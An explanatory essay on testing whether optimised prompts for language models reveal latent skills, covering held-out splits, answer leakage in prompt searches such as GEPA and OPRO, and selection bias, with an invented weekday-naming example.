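# Transfer to held-out problems as a test of whether a found prompt reveals a latent skill

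## What it means for a found prompt to transfer

Transfer to held-out problems is a test for hidden ability in language models. A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation or an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets during training. Once the weights are fixed, a user who leaves the other settings alone can change what the model does only by changing the prompt.

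The same model may fail a set of problems under one prompt and solve many of them under another, so people look for better prompts, by hand or by program. A prompt search starts from an ordinary request, the seed prompt, tries many variants on problems with known answers, and returns the one that did best, the found prompt. A found prompt transfers if it also works on data outside the examples it was fitted to. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), a paper on the statistics of such searches, treats achieving this with a finite set of examples as a central challenge.

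In an example with invented numbers, a model must name the weekday on which a date fell. The search uses 100 dates whose answers guide the writing of new prompts, and another 100 for choosing among the candidates. A further 200 dates, the held-out set, stay out of the search, and nobody runs the model on them until the prompt is final. On those 200, the seed prompt scores 41% (82 dates) and the found prompt scores 68% (136 dates). Guessing would get about one in seven right, since each weekday comes up equally often over the 400-year cycle of the Gregorian calendar. The question is whether the extra 27 points reveal a latent skill, meaning an ability that the fixed model already had but did not show under the seed prompt.

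The task is to name the weekday of any date, and each date is one problem. A skill belongs to the task rather than to a single problem. A single right answer could be a guess, and a single wrong one could come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls an isolated failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Transfer here means transfer from some problems of a task to other problems of the same task. New dates therefore count, but working out when Easter falls would be another task. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a study of written guides for AI systems, makes the same distinction. It tests a guide developed on some spreadsheets on new spreadsheets, and a move to code editing would be a different question.

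Transfer is evidence that the model has a latent skill, but a failure to transfer doesn't show that the skill is absent. If the found prompt had scored 41% on the held-out dates, no better than the seed, that would show that this search had produced a prompt fitted to its own dates. Long prompts are prone to this because they have room to store answers, and *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a number of search problems roughly proportional to the prompt's length is enough to prevent it. Another search, or a person, might still find a wording under which the model gets most weekdays right. Gwern (2020), a writer who experimented early with OpenAI's GPT-3 model, wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) also describes positive results on well-designed measures as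 much more reliable than negative ones.

### Two readings of a low score

Psychologists have long distinguished what someone can do from what they do on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who panics can perform badly despite having it. Similarly, a found prompt may raise a model's score by removing an obstacle to competence the model already had, or by supplying help that substitutes for competence.

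Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence, any of which could affect the weekday task. The request may add a demand unrelated to the calendar, such as reporting the day as a number under an unfamiliar numbering scheme. It may allow too little computation, for example by requiring a one-word answer, which rules out intermediate steps. Or a competing process inside the model may interfere, such as an association between "the 13th" and "Friday" that overrides a correct calculation. A prompt that removes the obstacle raises the score without adding to the model's calendar knowledge.

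The two readings call for different responses. Rewording the request is enough if someone asked it badly, but it won't help if the model cannot work out weekdays. In that case, the model's developer can train it further or give it a calendar program.

The stakes are higher in safety testing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that when Google DeepMind tests a model for dangerous capabilities, a low score is typically used to argue that the model can't cause severe harm and so needs no special safeguards. If the score was low only because the testers prompted badly, someone may find a better technique after the model has been released without sufficient protection. They concede that testers have no obvious point at which to stop looking, because there is always some way to improve the score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*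 (2026) concludes that a developer's own evaluation gives a lower bound on capability, never an upper bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further, arguing that without an account of how the testers elicited the behaviour, a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration.

The opposite error is to credit the model with something the prompt contributed. Someone who relies on the supposed skill will then be let down as soon as the prompt changes. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, separate what a model can do from what a person can do by using it. A prompt that contains a full recipe is still good evidence of what the person who holds it can do. For a safety evaluator, that may be more urgent than what the model can do.

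### Why "some prompt works" is not enough

In the essay *GPT 3*, Gwern proposed that what counts is "whether any prompt works". This is a sensible reply to people who declare a model incapable after one clumsy request, but it is too generous as a definition of ability, because some prompts work by supplying the answer. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs the correct answer without adding the numbers. Similarly, the prompt "Whatever the date, answer Tuesday" gives the correct weekday for 14 July 1789 without requiring the model to work it out.

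Requiring success on many problems helps the definition only if the prompt stays the same. Harding and Sharadin describe a prompting strategy as a procedure that turns a problem into an input for the model, and they allow any function from problems to inputs. A shared prompt is a very simple function that puts the same words around every date. With a separate prompt for each problem, the function can be a table that attaches "answer Tuesday" to one date and "answer Friday" to the next. The model would then score 100% on every date in the table, with all the knowledge of weekdays coming from the table.

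Harding and Sharadin require more than reliable success. On their analysis, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. To check that explanation, they suggest testing whether the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, such as 24 in place of 23, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant, such as "the sum of" in place of a plus sign. The prompt that always tells the model to answer Tuesday fails the first check when the date changes to 15 July. A held-out test with a shared prompt applies this check 200 times by changing the date while keeping the wording fixed. It does not apply the second check, so a found prompt could pass and still depend on an odd detail of phrasing.

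Whether that dependence counts against the model is partly a matter of definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability present when the average score across a range of problems and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A model that succeeds with one peculiar prompt but fails with a thousand others would not meet this standard. But the paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. A found prompt is evidence of a latent capability, and a single good prompt can be enough to show one.

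*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex models, counts a model as capable of a task if prompt engineering or a similar technique can make it perform the task by drawing on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". The requirement that the technique add no new capabilities is right, but a high score does not show that a particular prompt meets it.

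### The inference and its rivals

The case for a latent skill is therefore an argument with premises:

1. The search never saw the answers to the held-out problems.
2. Those answers cannot be predicted from patterns in the search set.
3. The found prompt does not supply the method.
4. The gain is larger than chance would produce.
5. Therefore the model supplied the skill.

The argument works by elimination. Each premise rules out one other way a prompt could raise a score. If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support, though it may still be true.

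The simplest alternative to a latent skill is that the model copies answers from the prompt. Suppose the found prompt includes the example "14 July 1789 was a Tuesday", and the held-out set asks about the same date, written as 14/7/1789. The model can then copy the answer without working out the weekday. Keeping the held-out answers out of the search prevents this, provided the held-out problems are actually different and not just stored in a separate file. Scoring a prompt on the same problem used to find it does not test transfer.

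Learned patterns are harder to spot, because no answer has to leak from one set to the other. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, describe the assumption behind relying on a clean split, which is that learning Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. They also explain why this can fail. One answer may be much more common than the rest, or words in the question may correlate with particular answers. Suppose most of the dates in a day-of-the-week task came from the front pages of a Sunday newspaper. A search would soon find "when in doubt, answer Sunday", which would transfer well to held-out dates from the same source. One in seven would also be too low a baseline for guessing.

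In the weekday task, anyone who knows the calendar rule can work out every held-out answer from one dated example in the search set. This premise therefore has to mean that no shortcut predicts the held-out answers, where a shortcut is a method that works without the skill in question. If the search itself worked out the calendar rule from its 100 dates and wrote it into the prompt, the problem would be with the premise about method.

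A held-out score cannot distinguish a prompt that reveals a latent skill from one that teaches the model a method. Suppose the found prompt explains how to work out the day of the week for a date: take the last two digits of the year, add a quarter of that number rounded down, add the day of the month, add a code for the month and another for the century, divide by seven, and count the remainder from Sunday as zero. For 14 July 1789, the sum is 89 + 22 + 14 + 6 + 4 = 135, and the remainder is 2, which means Tuesday. With a small correction for January and February in leap years, this method works on every date in the Gregorian calendar, so the prompt would transfer as well as any prompt could. But the model would have shown only that it can follow instructions and do arithmetic. Only reading the prompt can reveal whether it teaches a method, and it is not always clear where a hint ends and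 a method begins.

A found prompt can also succeed by luck. If a search tries 20 prompts on one date and each produces a random weekday, the chance that at least one gives the right day is about 95%. Over 200 held-out dates, guessing would produce about 29 correct answers, so it can't plausibly explain a score of 136. But the premise concerns the gain over the seed prompt, and a small gain could be due to chance even when both scores are well above guessing. A rise from 82 correct dates to 86 could easily depend on which dates happened to be in the held-out set.

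The argument works by elimination, but its four premises do not rule out memorisation. Dates not used in the search may still have been in the model's training data. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who tells Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen every vase before and memorised the labels. A model could likewise have stored the weekday of 14 July 1789 from a history of the French Revolution, and a good prompt might help it retrieve that fact. The success would then come from the model, but from its memory rather than from calendar calculation. Millière and Rathkopf make the same distinction for arithmetic, since a giant table of memorised sums is no help with a new sum and so would not amount to competence at addition. Testing on obscure dates makes memorisation a less plausible explanation. The objection does not apply to a task such as recalling birthplaces, where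 the tester is looking for stored facts.

The conclusion is also a matter of degree. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the claims that a capability is absent, partially present and robustly present. With the seed prompt, the imagined model scored 41%, already far above guessing, so that prompt had revealed part of the skill, and the inference concerns only the additional 27 points. With the found prompt, it scores 68% and still gets 64 of the 200 dates wrong. If nearly all the newly correct dates fall in the twentieth century, the found prompt has revealed a narrower skill than naming the weekday of any date, and the claim should be equally narrow.

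## Searching for a prompt: one for all problems or one for each

Whether a found prompt can contain answers depends on what information was available to the search when it wrote the prompt. Most automatic searches generate new prompts, test them, and carry the best into the next round, as *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes. The known answers used for testing therefore influence which prompts are kept. In some methods, the program that writes the prompts is also given the answers. Answer leakage is any route by which answers to scored problems enter the prompt, and different kinds of search allow different routes.

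### What each kind of search has to work with

One early method, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), swaps single tokens, which are words or word fragments. It uses language models that fill in a blank. The prompt consists of the problem, a few trigger tokens that stay the same for every problem, and the blank. At each step, the program computes a gradient to estimate how much more probable the correct answers would become if another token replaced one of the trigger tokens. It then tests the most promising replacements on another batch of problems and keeps the best. For judging whether film reviews were positive, the search produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which was placed after each review. With these trigger tokens, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the hand-written "this movie was".

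AutoPrompt uses the correct answers to choose every token swap, though it never writes an answer down. If 25 of the 100 search dates in the weekday task happened to be Tuesdays, tokens that push the model towards "Tuesday" whatever the date would score well. For some tasks, AutoPrompt also learns from the labelled examples which output words to count as each answer, and its words for a positive review included "Cris" and "philanthrop". If a tester lets the search choose these words, it can store what it learned from the examples in that choice as well as in the prompt.

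*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches for prompts without using gradients from the tested model. A small network writes a prompt of two or five tokens and receives a reward that depends on the model's output. The resulting prompts were often gibberish too. Deng and colleagues warn that if the reward is only the probability of the right label, the search may find a prompt that makes one label very likely for any input. They therefore added a large bonus for each example the model gets right.

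A search can also go outside the vocabulary. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into a vector, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. A program can put its own vectors in front of the problem and use gradients to adjust their numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The search uses the answers as AutoPrompt does, but nobody can read the resulting vectors. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* cites earlier proofs that learned vectors can make a transformer, the standard design for language models, memorise any finite set of problems. It proves that this guarantee does not extend to prompts made of words.

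Other methods have a language model write the candidates in ordinary English. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). A proposing model receives a few problems with their answers and guesses the instruction that would produce those answers. The program scores the guesses on random subsets of the search set, drops the weak ones, and returns the instruction with the best score. Because the proposing model is given the answers as text, it could write one of them into the instruction, such as "14 July 1789 was a Tuesday".

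*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which adds a record of earlier attempts. Each request to the proposing model contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three of the problems used in the search and their answers. The model writes eight new instructions, the program scores them, and the cycle repeats. On school arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 60.8% with "Let's solve the problem." and 80.2% with an instruction that OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The second figure is slightly inflated because the paper lists whichever instruction did best on the test problems. Still, the instruction contains no arithmetic and no answers, so the model must have supplied both.

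Even when the answers are hidden from the search, the model proposing prompts can also supply answers of its own. In some OPRO runs, GPT-4 wrote instructions for PaLM 2-L. If the proposing model is better at calendar problems than the tested model, it can work out a weekday and put it in the prompt, or write down the rule for finding one.

Some searches choose worked examples, which are solved problems placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. MIPROv2, which *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses as a comparison for its own method, searches for instructions and examples together. Such prompts contain answers by design, which inflates the score on any search problem printed in the prompt, but the held-out test remains valid as long as the examples and the held-out problems are different. Answers can also enter the prompt in a search that is supposed to write only instructions.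 *GEPA* cites an earlier finding that such searches improved scores mainly by adding near-examples to the text.

Their own method, GEPA, gives the writer of the prompt the most information:

1. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few search problems and keeps the full transcripts, including the model's reasoning and any use of tools.
2. An evaluation program returns a score and written feedback, such as the error message from a failed piece of code.
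3. A language model receives the prompt, transcripts, scores and feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new version does better on the same few problems, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on the selection set, the problems for choosing among candidates.
5. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that do best on at least one selection problem, favouring prompts that lead on many. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average.

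The instructions to the rewriting model could lead it to copy details of the search problems into the prompt. They tell it to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and include it, because the tested model may not have that information later. This is sensible for building a product, but in the weekday task a niche fact might be the answer to a problem, as in the feedback "wrong, 14 July 1789 was a Tuesday". *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) notes that an optimizer that sees every success and failure could inflate its score by pasting those problems, or paraphrases of them, into the prompt. One of GEPA's published prompts, for looking up documents, contains the sample query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks like a remnant of a search problem.

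Agrawal and colleagues limit the risk by letting the search use the text and answers of the search set but only scores from the selection set. A prompt can still score well by luck, but the scores don't give the rewriting model anything to copy. The same precaution applies wherever people use GEPA, including for programs that carry out research, as in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026).

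### How much a short prompt can hold

By a rough count, a short prompt can contain the answers to a whole search set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can hold log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so 20 tokens can hold about 312 bits. A weekday is one of seven possibilities, which takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so the weekdays for 100 dates take about 281 bits. There are therefore about three billion times as many 20-token prompts as possible answer keys.

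In principle, then, a 20-token prompt could encode all the answers to the search set, but not the answers to the 200 held-out dates, because those weren't used in the search.

The count is an upper limit, and an actual search is unlikely to get near it. The model would have to decode the right weekday for each date from those 20 tokens, which nobody has trained it to do. A readable sentence also carries far less information than 20 freely chosen tokens. But encoding only some of the answers is enough to raise a score, and a prompt of several hundred words has room to list dates and their weekdays without any code.

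Learned vectors hold much more. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and trained a separate vector for each text until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book using a single vector. It could also reproduce 792 tokens of random words, which it could not have known or guessed.

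### A separate prompt for each problem

A per-problem prompt comes from a search on one problem. It has enough room to store that problem's answer, since a day of the week takes less than three bits and a single token can hold more than fifteen.

Bhargava and colleagues showed how little such a success proves. They searched separately for each of a set of Wikipedia passages, looking for up to ten tokens to put in front of the passage so that the model's top prediction would match the actual next token. With three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models knew what Wikipedia said, because the same kind of search could also produce other continuations. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model initially rated most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time, and it could even force some of the least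 likely tokens with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. If a search can make a model output "Friday" about as easily as "Tuesday", getting "Tuesday" is no evidence that the model can work out weekdays.

Long answers are harder to plant in a prompt than short ones. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that, for any model, there are some long answers that no short prompt can produce, because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers. If ten tokens lead a model to write a page of correct proof, most of the proof must have come from somewhere other than the prompt. A test that checks only a final number or a weekday doesn't support the same inference, because a short prompt can plant an answer that short.

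People sometimes deliberately fit prompts to the problems they will be scored on. Agrawal and colleagues did this to get fast low-level programs for an AMD chip, giving GEPA the same tasks for both search and selection. Before the search, GPT-4o's programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. GEPA's search raised this to 30.52%, and one prompt from the search, applied to every task, reached 26.85%, so a shared prompt kept most of the gain. This isn't evidence of transfer, because the search had already worked on all of those tasks. It also doesn't show a latent skill, because the feedback included passages from technical manuals.

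*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* also compares per-problem and joint prompts, using 90 problems from the 2023 to 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Four models attempted the problems without a prompt, with one general sentence, with a hint written for each problem, and with all 90 hints joined into one long prompt. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

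| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 45 | 76 |
| "Please provide a strict proof step by step" | 13 | 21 | 45 | 76 |
| Hint for this problem | 49 | 73 | 80 | 88 |
| All 90 hints | 34 | 63 | 62 | 80 |

The pattern was the same with a single attempt per problem. The hints raised the four scores from 12 to 42, 19 to 72, 30 to 75 and 59 to 84.

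These gains are large, but no search produced the hints. The researchers made each one by compressing a solution to about a tenth of its length, keeping the core idea and leaving out key steps. In one problem from the paper's appendix, the solver is given three equations in the logarithms of x, y and z and must find a number derived from them. The hint substitutes a, b and c for the logarithms, lists the resulting linear equations, and includes a suggestion to add and subtract them to isolate each unknown. It also gives the expression to compute, |4a + 3b + 2c|, but not the final answer, 33.

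So this hint gives away the method and leaves the model some algebra. If the other hints are similar, the jump from 21 to 73 shows that Qwen-14B can often carry out a solution that it could not find unaided. That is a real ability, but narrower than solving competition problems. The paper openly recommends putting the key information of an answer into the prompt, so that the model can piece the techniques together.

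The joined prompt included every problem's own hint, so it did not test transfer, even though the same text accompanied all 90 problems and three of the four models kept about half or more of the gain. A transfer test would join the hints for the 2023 and 2024 problems and score the models on the 2025 problems. Models did worse with the joined prompt than with individual hints partly because they used the wrong hint. For example, one model applied a recipe for counting arrangements to the logarithm problem and answered 13.

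In GEPA's own AIME experiment, Agrawal and colleagues searched for a prompt on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on problems from 2025. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 49.3% to 59.3%, and that of the smaller Qwen3 8B rose from 27.3% to 32.0%. These gains are much smaller than the ones from tailored hints, and ten points on a 30-problem test is three problems, but both models improved on problems the search had not used.

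The general sentence in the AIME table did not change any count. Short prompts might still help, since the researchers tried only one and did not search for a better one. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* argues that a short prompt mainly affects the beginning of a long answer and has less influence further on. Consistent with this, the models given the general sentence tended to make their first mistake later, even though they didn't solve more problems.

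### When a long prompt drowns out the question

A very long prompt has the opposite problem. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that a long enough prompt makes a model give the same answer to different questions. The theorem measures success by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer, so a lower loss means a more likely answer.

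The theorem applies to any transformer and any small margin ε, once the prompt exceeds a certain length, which depends on the model and grows faster than the length of the answer. If such a prompt makes the model give answer y to question x with loss α, it also makes the model give y to any other question x′ with the same length and last token, with a loss of at most α + ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the model gives the intended answer to x 90% of the time, it gives that same answer to x′ at least 81% of the time, whether or not it is correct for x′. The theorem assumes that the answer is longer than the question, but a version in the appendix removes this condition by comparing the prompt's length with the combined length of the question and answer.

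The proof depends on attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens by taking a weighted average over the whole input. In a given model, there is a fixed limit on how many times more one token can weigh than another. The question's share of the average is therefore roughly proportional to its length divided by the prompt's length. As the prompt grows, this share shrinks, and replacing x with x′ makes less difference to the model's next token. The last tokens of x and x′ must match because the model predicts the next token from the last position in the input. The small differences add up over the answer's tokens, so the proof works only if the prompt's length grows at least with the square of the answer's length.

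"14 July 1789" and "15 July 1789" are questions of this kind. With a long enough prompt, a model that answers "Tuesday" to the first would almost always answer "Tuesday" to the second, which is wrong. The theorem does not specify how long the prompt must be for any real model. The 90 joined AIME hints were evidently too short, since GPT-OSS-120B still solved 80 problems with them, and a model that confuses two hints is not giving one answer to everything. Still, the paper concludes that a very long prompt that solves a single mathematical problem very probably encodes the answer. A tester can check whether it does by changing the question and keeping the prompt the same.

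### Trying each prompt on the other problems

A tester who has a separate prompt for each problem can run each prompt on all the other problems and put the results in a table, with a row for each prompt and a column for each problem. The table should record the model's answers as well as whether they were right, because the pattern of wrong answers is informative.

The example below uses invented results. The model gave the wrong weekday for four dates under the seed prompt, and a separate search for each date found a prompt that corrected the answer. The correct weekday is in brackets at the top of each column.

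| Prompt found for | 14 July 1789 (Tue) | 4 July 1776 (Thu) | 20 July 1969 (Sun) | 6 June 1944 (Tue) | Right on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | Wed | Fri | Mon | Mon | – |
| 14 July 1789 | Tue | Tue | Tue | Tue | 1 |
| 4 July 1776 | Tue | Thu | Sun | Mon | 2 |
| 20 July 1969 | Wed | Fri | Sun | Mon | 0 |
| 6 June 1944 | Tue | Thu | Sun | Tue | 3 |

All four prompts succeed on their own date, so a report that gave only those results would show a perfect score, even though two of the prompts carry an answer. The prompt for 14 July 1789 makes the model answer "Tuesday" to everything, and it is right about 6 June 1944 only because that was also a Tuesday. The prompt for 20 July 1969 changes only the answer for its own date, as it would if it contained the sentence "20 July 1969 was a Sunday".

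With the prompts for 4 July 1776 and 6 June 1944, by contrast, the model's answers change with the date and are mostly right on dates not used in the search. A prompt that elicits a skill would produce this pattern in the table, but so would a prompt that spells out the calendar rule.

The seed prompt scores about 41% (again an invented figure) on the full search set of 100 dates. A prompt that always gives the same weekday should be right on about 14% of the other dates, and one that contains a single dated fact should stay near 41%. Only a prompt that helps with weekdays in general should score clearly higher. The full table takes 10,000 runs, but testing each prompt on ten other dates takes only 1,000 and is enough to identify most of the prompts that contain answers.

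If the table contains only dates that the model failed, the tester should run the seed prompt on them again. When a model's answers vary from run to run, some of the failures were due to chance, and the model will get those dates right without a new prompt. The tester should compare a new prompt's score with the seed prompt's score on the second run, which may be well above zero.

The closest published example compares tasks instead of single problems. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) searched for a prompt on one task in a game and then tried it on the game's other tasks. On a task called PutNext, no prompt found on another task scored above 15%, although prompts found on PutNext showed some promise on other tasks. Prompts from other problems can therefore do poorly on a problem even when its own prompt does well on them. If only its own prompt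 works on a problem, that prompt may contain the answer, or the problem may need something that the other prompts don't bring out.

For the same reason, the table is useful only when the problems require a common skill. In a table of the AIME hints, each hint would probably succeed on few problems besides its own, because advice about logarithms doesn't help with counting arrangements. We could infer little from this about the models' mathematical ability. A fairer test of the logarithm hint would use other systems of logarithmic equations.

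A prompt that scores well across its row is a natural candidate for a shared prompt. Each search used only its own date, so every other entry in the row is a small test on an unseen problem. But if the tester picks the best of 100 rows, those dates have been used to select the prompt, and the winner's score will be partly due to luck. Measuring its gain requires dates outside the table.

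## Dividing the problems before the search

To measure a prompt's gain fairly, the tester has to set aside problems before the search starts and keep the search from using them. The usual way is to divide the problems into three sets.

The search may use everything about the search set. It should get only scores from the selection set, for choosing among candidates, as in GEPA. The tester opens the held-out set only after fixing the prompt, the model's settings and the software that reads the answers. The tester then scores the seed prompt and the found prompt on it and reports both results, whatever they are.

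The selection set needs its own problems because a prompt can contain answers to the search problems, and comparing prompts on those problems would favour whichever contained the most answers. A separate held-out set is also needed because luck usually inflates the winner's selection score. Suppose a search produces 20 candidates that would all get 41% of dates right in the long run, no better than the seed prompt. On 100 selection dates, a prompt's score typically misses its long-run value by about five points, so if the 20 errors are independent, the best score will be around 50%. The winner would appear to beat the seed prompt by nine points, but it would score about 41% on the held-out dates. With real candidates the false gain is smaller, because they are tested on the same dates and make many of the same mistakes.

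The held-out set gives this protection only once. If a tester sees a disappointing held-out score, rewords the prompt and tries again on the same problems, the held-out set becomes a second set for selecting prompts. Only a fresh batch of problems fully fixes this.

How a set is used matters more than what it is called. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a model to write prompts and compared it with GEPA and another optimizer. They picked each optimizer's best prompt on a validation set and scored it on a test set, which is the division described here. But their own prompt-writing model read batches of ten questions from the same validation set, so that set was a search set for the model. They also discarded training questions on which good prompts did no better than bad ones, up to half of the questions in some benchmarks, but didn't filter the validation or test sets.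 Filtering the test set this way would have exaggerated every gain, because it would have left only questions on which the prompt makes a difference.

### When one set does two jobs

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the error that comes from treating selection scores as results. In their main experiments, a Qwen model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instruction, and the program adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on the selection set. They kept 600 other problems out of the loop. The final instruction's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection problems, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

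Luck had so much influence because few of the new versions were improvements. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, beat the instruction they competed with. Established optimizers also have this problem. With 16 selection problems, validation scores overstated the gain by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 problems not used for selection, the average bias disappeared, though a single estimate was still off by about six points.

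One set can also supply both the feedback for writing new prompts and the scores for choosing among them. In their early runs, Hu and Tang showed the model failures from the selection set. Enlarging the set therefore changed both the precision of the scores and the information the model had for writing prompts. This was one reason they ran a second study with a design fixed in advance. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* covers 17 edited prompts from searches in which the validation problems also provided feedback. The average gain was 7.9 points on those problems and 5.2 on test problems. Twelve of the searches improved the validation score. Nine of those also improved the test score, and the other three each lowered it by one problem.

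A search can raise the score on the selection problems while lowering it on held-out ones. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one search on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, gained 15.6 points on the selection problems and lost 3.2 on the held-out ones. A very small selection set may also fail to distinguish between candidates. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim both got 16 of 24 development problems right, but on 120 held-out problems one got ten more right than the other.

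### Earlier practice

OPRO, the method that shows a language model its best earlier instructions with their scores, had no selection set by default. For school arithmetic, its developers used 3.5% of the training problems, about 260, both to write instructions and to rank them. They then scored the results on 1,319 test problems. They left out a selection set for simplicity and defended the choice with an experiment in which they set aside a validation set as large as the search set and found that scores on the two rose and fell together. They argued that overfitting does less harm if every candidate overfits to a similar extent, because the instruction with the best search score is then still likely to do best on new problems. They acknowledged that search scores were often 5 to 20 points higher than test scores.

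This is a reasonable argument for ranking prompts by their search scores, but not for trusting those scores as measurements. It also depends on the candidates being alike. Many of OPRO's instructions were a single sentence of general advice, too short to hold copied answers. A search that produces long prompts may compare one that contains ten copied answers with one that contains none, and the copied answers could give the worse prompt the higher search score.

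Few-shot learning means picking up a task from a handful of examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers had credited language models with this ability while using many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. They tested ways of choosing a prompt with only the handful. One was cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the examples and checks how well the model predicts them from the rest. Another favours the prompt under which the model needs the least extra information to reproduce the labels. Both did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing with the extra examples. Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated few-shot ability.

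Suppose the found prompt for the weekday task contains three solved dates. Good performance with this prompt would not show that the model can learn the task from three examples, because finding the prompt took 200 labelled dates. The model may still have a latent skill, since the labels affected only the prompt, not its weights. Reports of the result should give the sizes of the search and selection sets along with the score.

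### What to divide by

Two different problems can share most of what it takes to answer them. Assigning problems individually at random then puts closely related ones in both the search set and the held-out set. Problems with a common source, template or topic should stay in the same set.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the 400 dates in the weekday task come from 40 years, ten from each. If the tester divides them by date, more than nine in ten held-out dates will share a year with at least one search date. A found prompt could then list the weekday of 1 January for each search year. The entry for 1789 would be Thursday, and the model could count forward 194 days to reach Tuesday 14 July. It would have to count correctly, but it would not need to know how weekdays shift from one year to the next.

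If the tester divides the problems by year, with 10 years for the search, 10 for selection and 20 held out, the list no longer includes the year of any held-out date. The model then has to work out how the weekday shifts between a listed year and an unlisted one, which is much of the skill being tested. If a prompt gained 27 points when the problems were divided by date but only five when they were divided by year, most of the 27-point gain probably came from facts about particular years.

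The stricter division makes the result less certain because the 200 held-out dates come from only 20 years. If the model gets a whole year wrong, ten answers fail together. The tester needs to assign the years at random. If the search years were all in the twentieth century and the held-out years all in the eighteenth, the test would also measure whether the prompt works for another century.

The right unit for dividing the problems depends on what they share. The test set in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, for example, shares no topic with the problems used in the search. But no choice of unit helps if the whole collection has the same flaw. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026), which examines automatic searches for better software around a model, found the same artefact in the search, validation and test sets of a mathematics benchmark. A gain on the test set could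 therefore come from the artefact, without any improvement in mathematical reasoning.

### A test on clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used all three sets and divided them by source. They wanted a language model to compare AI-written medical notes with the transcript of the consultation and identify missing facts. Each pair in their test was a correct note and a copy with an error. Their main measure was how often the model gave the flawed copy the lower score in pairs with a missing fact. Ties counted half, so guessing would give 50%.

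An August 2026 experiment used GEPA to improve two checking prompts, with 45 consultations for the search, 20 for selection and 47 held out. All the pairs from a consultation went into the same group because they share a transcript, a correct note and a list of facts. The original prompts had already been run on the held-out consultations, which does no harm if the results aren't used in the search. Each winning prompt was run on the held-out consultations only once, at the end.

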